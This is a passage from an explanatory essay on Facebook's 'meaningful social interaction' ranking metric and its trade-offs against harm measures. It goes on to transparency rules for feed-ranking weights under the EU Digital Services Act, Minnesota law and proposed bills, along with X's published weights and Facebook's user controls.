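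Suppose that, in a test, the removal cuts views of false posts by 15% and total MSI by 1% (invented figures). Comments and reactions on deep reshares account for 0.9 percentage points of the MSI loss, and conversations between friends account for the other 0.1. The 1% total may overstate the trade-off, because nine-tenths of it consists of interactions that staff suspected of doing harm but that MSI counts as benefits. The company needs to compare the remaining tenth with the fall in views of false posts.

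MSI could have been a reasonable guardrail if a fall in it had predicted fewer visits. But by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits. Facebook could have used sessions as the guardrail instead, as it did with the "bad for the world" model. That would still have put usage ahead of the harm measures, but it would not have counted an argument under a reshared rumour as a benefit in itself.

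This problem largely didn't arise with the angry reaction because Facebook changed the metric as well as the ranking. Once an angry reaction was worth no points, losing one couldn't lower MSI. But redefining a metric changes the total even if nobody behaves differently. A company can keep its figures comparable by calculating the old and new versions for every arm during the changeover.

The harm measures were also flawed, because they relied on software that missed most bad posts in some languages. And a broad change to reshares would slow appeals for missing people and other useful posts. These were good reasons to run a larger test with better measurements, but they don't explain why the final decision should have depended on MSI.

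### Facebook's reply

In October 2021 Zuckerberg denied that Facebook put profit ahead of wellbeing. He cited the MSI change as evidence, which he said the company had made knowing that people would spend less time on Facebook (*Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*). According to Entrepreneur, he also argued that making people angry for profit would be illogical, since advertisers don't want their ads next to angry content. Monika Bickert, the company's head of global policy management, told the Associated Press that it had not "prioritized engagement over safety" (Fortune, 2021).

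Facebook's staff memo *Our Position on Polarization and Elections* concedes that the 2018 change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. The rest of the memo repeats the company's other defences of MSI and adds that polarization had fallen in some countries where many people use social media.

These replies answer the charge that Facebook set out to make people angry, and the internal documents don't show that it did. But the replies don't explain the condition on the downstream change, which concerned MSI rather than time spent. The November 2019 research note that Metz cites also weakens the claim of sacrifice, because staff listed revenue there among the measures that had improved under MSI in 2018.

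Facebook later moved partway towards Stepanov's proposal. In August 2021 it announced it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive topics such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had outweighed the benefits.

Such changes also need monitoring, because reducing political arguments can reduce news too. The earlier experiment that removed reshares left people knowing less about current events. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a fall in news visibility over those years to Facebook's algorithm changes.

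### From friends' conversations to recommended video

Facebook's ranking team was moving away from MSI before the documents became public. In early 2019, it judged that improving the ranking of public content was a "better strategy" for increasing visits. By October 2022, people spent more than half of their time in the Facebook app watching videos, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg admits he missed a social networking trend* (2022). Zuckerberg now wanted to build a "discovery engine" that would recommend all kinds of content.

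Meaningful social interaction (MSI) is a poor measure of a feed of strangers' videos, because a user could enjoy watching them all evening without raising MSI. In 2021 Facebook still said the metric's aim was interactions between family and friends, but it is unclear whether teams at Meta still have MSI targets.

Meta's research from 2025 and 2026 on recommended video describes different aims, mainly matching people's interests and getting them to come back. Meta's engineers judge changes by survey answers, engagement, visits and retention. The main feed still predicts comments and shares, but conversation between friends is now one of many inputs.

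### A checklist for reviewing weights

1. When an employee objects to a weight before launch, write down what measurement would prove the objection right and when someone will check it.
2. Compare how often people take each rewarded action on good and bad posts. Do this separately for each reaction, topic and country.
3. Keep a holdout for at least a year, and test suspect weights by setting them to zero for a small group.
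4. Reopen a weight if its action is more common on bad posts, if people dislike receiving it, or if several producers report making worse posts to earn it.
5. Check that demotions still move the highest-scoring posts down.
6. Before testing a remedy, agree on the largest acceptable loss, and measure it with something other than the metric under suspicion.
7. If that metric falls anyway, work out how much of the loss comes from the interactions that the remedy was meant to reduce.

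## What outsiders can check

Nearly every item on that checklist depends on data that only the company has. Outsiders can follow Facebook's two reviews because Haugen disclosed internal documents, and lawsuits have since made others public. To judge another platform's weights without a leak or a lawsuit, a regulator or researcher would need the objective metric, the guardrails and their limits, the weights, the results of the experiments used to choose them, and the results of any long-run holdouts.

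The weights are the easiest of these to publish, but outsiders can learn little from them alone. In the earlier example with three arms, the company would publish the same weights whether it launched arm A because B would have breached its limit on lost revenue or because nobody had tested B. Someone who also had the revenue limit and the results for every arm could work out how much improvement the company had turned down and how much revenue that improvement would have cost.

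Two laws cover parts of this list, the European Union's Digital Services Act and a 2024 Minnesota law.

| Evidence | Digital Services Act | Minnesota's law |
|---|---|---|
| Objective metric | Only to regulators who ask | Not required |
| Guardrails and limits | Only to regulators who ask | Not required |
| Ranking weights | The main criteria and the reasons for their relative importance | How quality and users' stated preferences are weighted against other signals |
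| Experiment results | To regulators and approved researchers who ask | Public, for tests on 1,000 or more users, but only for some outcomes |
| Long-run holdouts | No duty to run them | No duty to run them |

### What European law requires

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe the "main parameters" of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and explain any options users have for changing the parameters. They don't have to give numerical weights. A platform could write that predicted comments count for more than predicted likes because commenting takes more effort. That would be true whether the comment weight was 5 or 15, even though those two weights put the posts in the first worked example in opposite orders.

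Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year whether their services, including their recommendation systems, pose serious risks, for example to elections, children or mental wellbeing. They must reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and publish reports on all of this, though they may remove confidential information first.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators require a platform to explain how it designed and tested its ranking, and lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. The detailed rules for researchers took effect in October 2025 and list A/B test results as an example of the data they may request. Researchers should ask for the result and margin of error for every arm, because the winning arm's measured gain is usually exaggerated. A platform can object that a request would expose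 trade secrets, but a regulator decides whether to change the request.

Decisions under the Act have so far concerned access, choice and addictive design rather than particular weights. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed that isn't based on profiling, and to stop switching them back to the default. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok over infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, saying the company hadn't adequately assessed how these could harm wellbeing.

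### What Minnesota's law requires

The Minnesota law goes further on experiments. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), a platform must post on its website:

- how it assesses the quality of content and users' stated preferences, and how its ranking weights those assessments against other signals
- a description of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, with the conditions and certain results
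- how often users at eight points between the 10th and 99.9th percentiles comment, like, share and post, and how much time they spend
- its limits on how often an account can interact with others, and how many notifications it sends, including at night.

The threshold of 1,000 users would cover almost any useful test on a large platform. A test of that size, with 500 people in each of two arms, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more, which is three times the effect that leaving Facebook has on wellbeing. Because the duty also covers failed tests, outsiders could see how many arms a company had tried before one succeeded.

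But the law covers only results on what people view or engage with, and only for three kinds of content: posts that users rate as high or low quality, posts that fit or conflict with their stated preferences, and posts that break the platform's rules. It leaves out revenue, visits, retention and wellbeing. If it had applied to a test of removing downstream MSI, Facebook would have had to report whether people saw fewer posts that broke its rules, but not the loss of MSI that led it to reject the change. The law also sets no deadline for publishing results and doesn't require margins of error.

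The percentile figures show whether engagement signals come mostly from a few very active people. Suppose the median user writes no comments in a month, the 90th percentile is 2 and the 99th is 100. Out of every 100 users, the most active one writes at least 100 comments, while the 90 least active write at most 80 in total. A platform with figures like these should be wary of treating total comments as a measure of what its users want.

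The law took effect on 1 July 2025 (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *'Speech-police regime'*, 2025), but it has had little force against the largest companies. The trade group NetChoice (2025), whose members include Meta, Google and Snap, sued the day before. The state's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law against NetChoice's members until the court rules on the group's request for an injunction (MediaPost, *Minnesota Delays Enforcing Social Media 'Manipulation' Law*). The attorney general can sue over violations but users cannot (Minnesota Statutes, *Enforcement Authority*, 2024), so NetChoice's members have little reason to comply before a ruling.

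The two sides planned to finish their filings on the injunction by late January 2026. It is unclear whether the judge has ruled since. The law has not been repealed. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, passed in 2026, leaves the law's duties on ranking and experiments unchanged and adds a duty, from July 2027, to explain how a platform estimates users' ages.

### A formula with and without its weights

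X has published more than either law requires. The code it published in May 2026 showed which fifteen predicted actions the formula combined, and the company released the weights in August.

Without the weights, even someone who knew every prediction could rarely tell which of two posts would rank higher. They could be certain only if one post did better on every welcome action and worse on every unwelcome one. If the fifteen predictions were independent, that would be true of 1 pair in 16,384. Such pairs are more common in practice, because posts that people are likely to share are often ones they are also likely to like. But the posts that people argue about are typically strong on some actions and weak on others, so their order depends on the weights.

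Outsiders who know the weights can ask more specific questions. In August, X gave a predicted reply to an ordinary post ten times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues found limited evidence that replies reflect people's values less well than likes do, so a researcher could ask X whether it tested a lower weight for replies and what happened. Readers such as Mick can also compare releases to see when a weight changes.

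Outsiders can't tell from the code why X chose a weight. X might have settled on 5 for replies because users who got that weight in an experiment were more satisfied, or because they spent longer on the site, and the line of code would be the same. Outsiders also can't reproduce a stranger's feed, because the predictions depend on that person's past activity. And they have to trust that the public code, which lacked at least one switch in December, otherwise matches the code X uses.

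Meta's description of Facebook's feed lists its prediction models but gives no numbers. The models are sorted into three groups by how well they indicate whether a post is valuable, and listed alphabetically within each group. The first group includes the chance that a user will "meaningfully interact" with a post through some combination of actions such as commenting, reacting, resharing and viewing. It also includes the number of additional comments or replies a post is expected to get if the user comments on it or shares it. This last prediction resembles the downstream model that Stepanov's team wanted to restrict in 2020. The prediction of whether a post will be worth the user's time is in the second group.

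The list is too vague to show whether Facebook still gives a lot of weight to arguments that spread through reshares, and less to survey answers. Each model's influence varies with the person and the post, so the downstream prediction could have a tiny weight on political posts and a large one on family photos. Facebook could settle the question by publishing average weights by topic, which would reveal nothing about individual users.

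### The *Better Feeds* proposals

*Better Feeds*, by specialists convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposed that platforms publish their weights and data sources, the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to judge the teams that design the ranking. The team metrics would have been especially useful in Facebook's case, because Haugen could only speculate that bonuses had helped to protect downstream MSI. A published list of team goals would have shown whether that incentive existed.

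The group also wants platforms to publish the results of their year-long holdouts and have an independent auditor check them. Holdouts don't show how publishers and political parties respond to a change in weights. Under another proposal, which the group recommends for countries outside the United States, platforms would continuously publish samples of the public posts that spread furthest and of those that people see in a typical session. This would help researchers check whether posts became angrier after a change in weights, though they would still have to rule out other causes, such as an election.

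Minnesota's bill *SF 4380* (2026) would require platforms to disclose their ranking teams' goals and metrics each year, keep a holdout of at least 12 months covering all changes to the ranking, and undergo a yearly audit. Platforms could get an exemption from the holdout for changes that prevent immediate harm without raising engagement or revenue. Without an exemption, people in the holdout would go without a new protection for a year.

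The bill would let platforms disclose weights in four groups, ordered by how much each contributes to the ranking. This would avoid one problem with publishing the raw numbers, which led some of X's readers to believe that one report cancels 468 likes. But the groups are wide, so the public list wouldn't change if the comment weight rose from 5 to 15 and stayed in the top group.

Under the bill, a platform's default ranking would have to maximise at least one measure of long-term value to users, based on what they say in surveys or settings. The company would apparently choose the measure. It could pick a question that people rarely answer with low ratings, such as whether a post was worth their time. An auditor could confirm that the company had calculated the average correctly even if the question was a poor one. Outsiders could spot a poor question more easily if the company published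 the exact wording and response rate with the results.

### Gaming, trade secrets and free speech

Companies object that disclosure helps people manipulate the ranking. Meta says it gives less detail about the signals it uses to find problematic posts so that bad actors can't abuse its systems. This is a good argument for hiding how a detector works, but a weaker one for hiding weights. A spammer who learns that X gives a predicted report a weight of −234 still has to find out what makes the model predict a high chance of a report. *Better Feeds* and the Minnesota bill both call for disclosing inputs as well as weights, and the objection applies mainly to the inputs.

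Secrecy also hasn't prevented gaming. Facebook's 2018 announcement gave no point values, yet BuzzFeed and the Polish party worked out what did well by watching their own posts. Publishers with large audiences can learn this way faster than small ones, so publishing the weights might reduce their advantage. But it would also lead more producers to chase the same signals, which can hurt users when some producers are better at it than others.

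The second objection concerns trade secrets. Paul Taske of NetChoice said that Minnesota's law would make companies reveal "their most valuable, closely guarded tools" and threaten their ability to compete. This seems exaggerated for weights. The best weight on an action depends on how noisy a platform's predictions are and how its users behave, so a rival would gain little by copying the number. Twitter published its weights in 2023, and X did so again in 2026. Experiment results are more sensitive, because a description of a test can reveal a feature months before its launch. Publishing them a year later would remove most of that risk and still let outsiders judge the decision, but the Minnesota law doesn't provide for a delay.

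According to MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues*, NetChoice's main argument is that ranking is like a newspaper's editorial decisions, which the government can't constitutionally force an editor to explain. The group also argues that the phrase "quality of content" is too vague for companies to know what they must disclose.

Minnesota's lawyers answered a similar argument in a separate case about mental health warnings on social media. Their *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) cites *Volokh v. James*, a 2025 decision in which a federal appeals court treated a neutral duty to disclose content moderation policies as a regulation of commercial speech. The state argues that such a duty is lawful if the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a government interest, and not unduly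 burdensome.

That decision came from a court whose rulings don't bind Minnesota's federal judges. If they took the same approach, a table of weights would probably pass the first test easily, since a weight is a number in the company's code. An explanation of how a platform judges quality is closer to an editorial opinion. The duty to describe every experiment on 1,000 people is the easiest to challenge as burdensome, because a large platform runs so many.

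### Letting users change their own ranking

Outsiders' ability to check the company's choices would matter less if users could adjust the ranking themselves. Facebook already lets people choose favourite accounts, adjust how strongly it demotes low-quality posts, and switch to a tab with the newest posts first. Tapping "Show more" or "Show less" changes the scores of similar posts, but only temporarily.

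In October 2026 Facebook added plain-language controls over recommendations in its main feed and Reels. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that people can add to the interests Facebook has inferred, remove some of them, or describe to a chatbot what they want to see. When they mark a post as interesting or not, Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. Facebook says recommendations respond immediately.

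Such controls can bring in topics that people ask for, as the similar system on Instagram showed, but they are less likely to correct a bad weight. Suppose posts A and B from the first example are both about football, and a user asks for more football. With a comment weight of 15, they score 0.35 and 0.50. If the request adds 0.20 to each, they score 0.55 and 0.70, and B, which attracts more comments, still ranks first. To change the order, the user would have to ask for fewer arguments, and the system would have to recognise them. Facebook has published no evidence on how well its system does this.

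The controls may get little use. Less than 1% of people turned on Meta's option to hide like counts when it was off by default. Low use also makes the benefits hard to measure. If 2% of users try the new prompt and it raises their satisfaction by 0.1 standard deviations, the average across everyone offered it rises by only 0.002. Detecting that would take about 4 million survey answers in each arm. Comparing people who use the prompt with people who don't would be easier but misleading, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. A better test would randomise only the people who open the prompt, giving half of them the working version at once and the others a few weeks later. If the effect is 0.1 standard deviations, about 1,600 answers per arm would be enough.

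Outsiders can more easily check whether a platform follows users' instructions. A user who removes a topic might see it fall from 10 of the previous 200 posts to 4 of the next 200, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Fifty volunteers who pooled their counts could get a clear answer, especially if each removed one of two topics, chosen at random.

Even user controls that work perfectly protect only the people who use them. A user who opts out of political arguments stops seeing them, but publishers and parties still write for the millions of people on the default weights, and strangers can still join an argument about someone who has never used the app.
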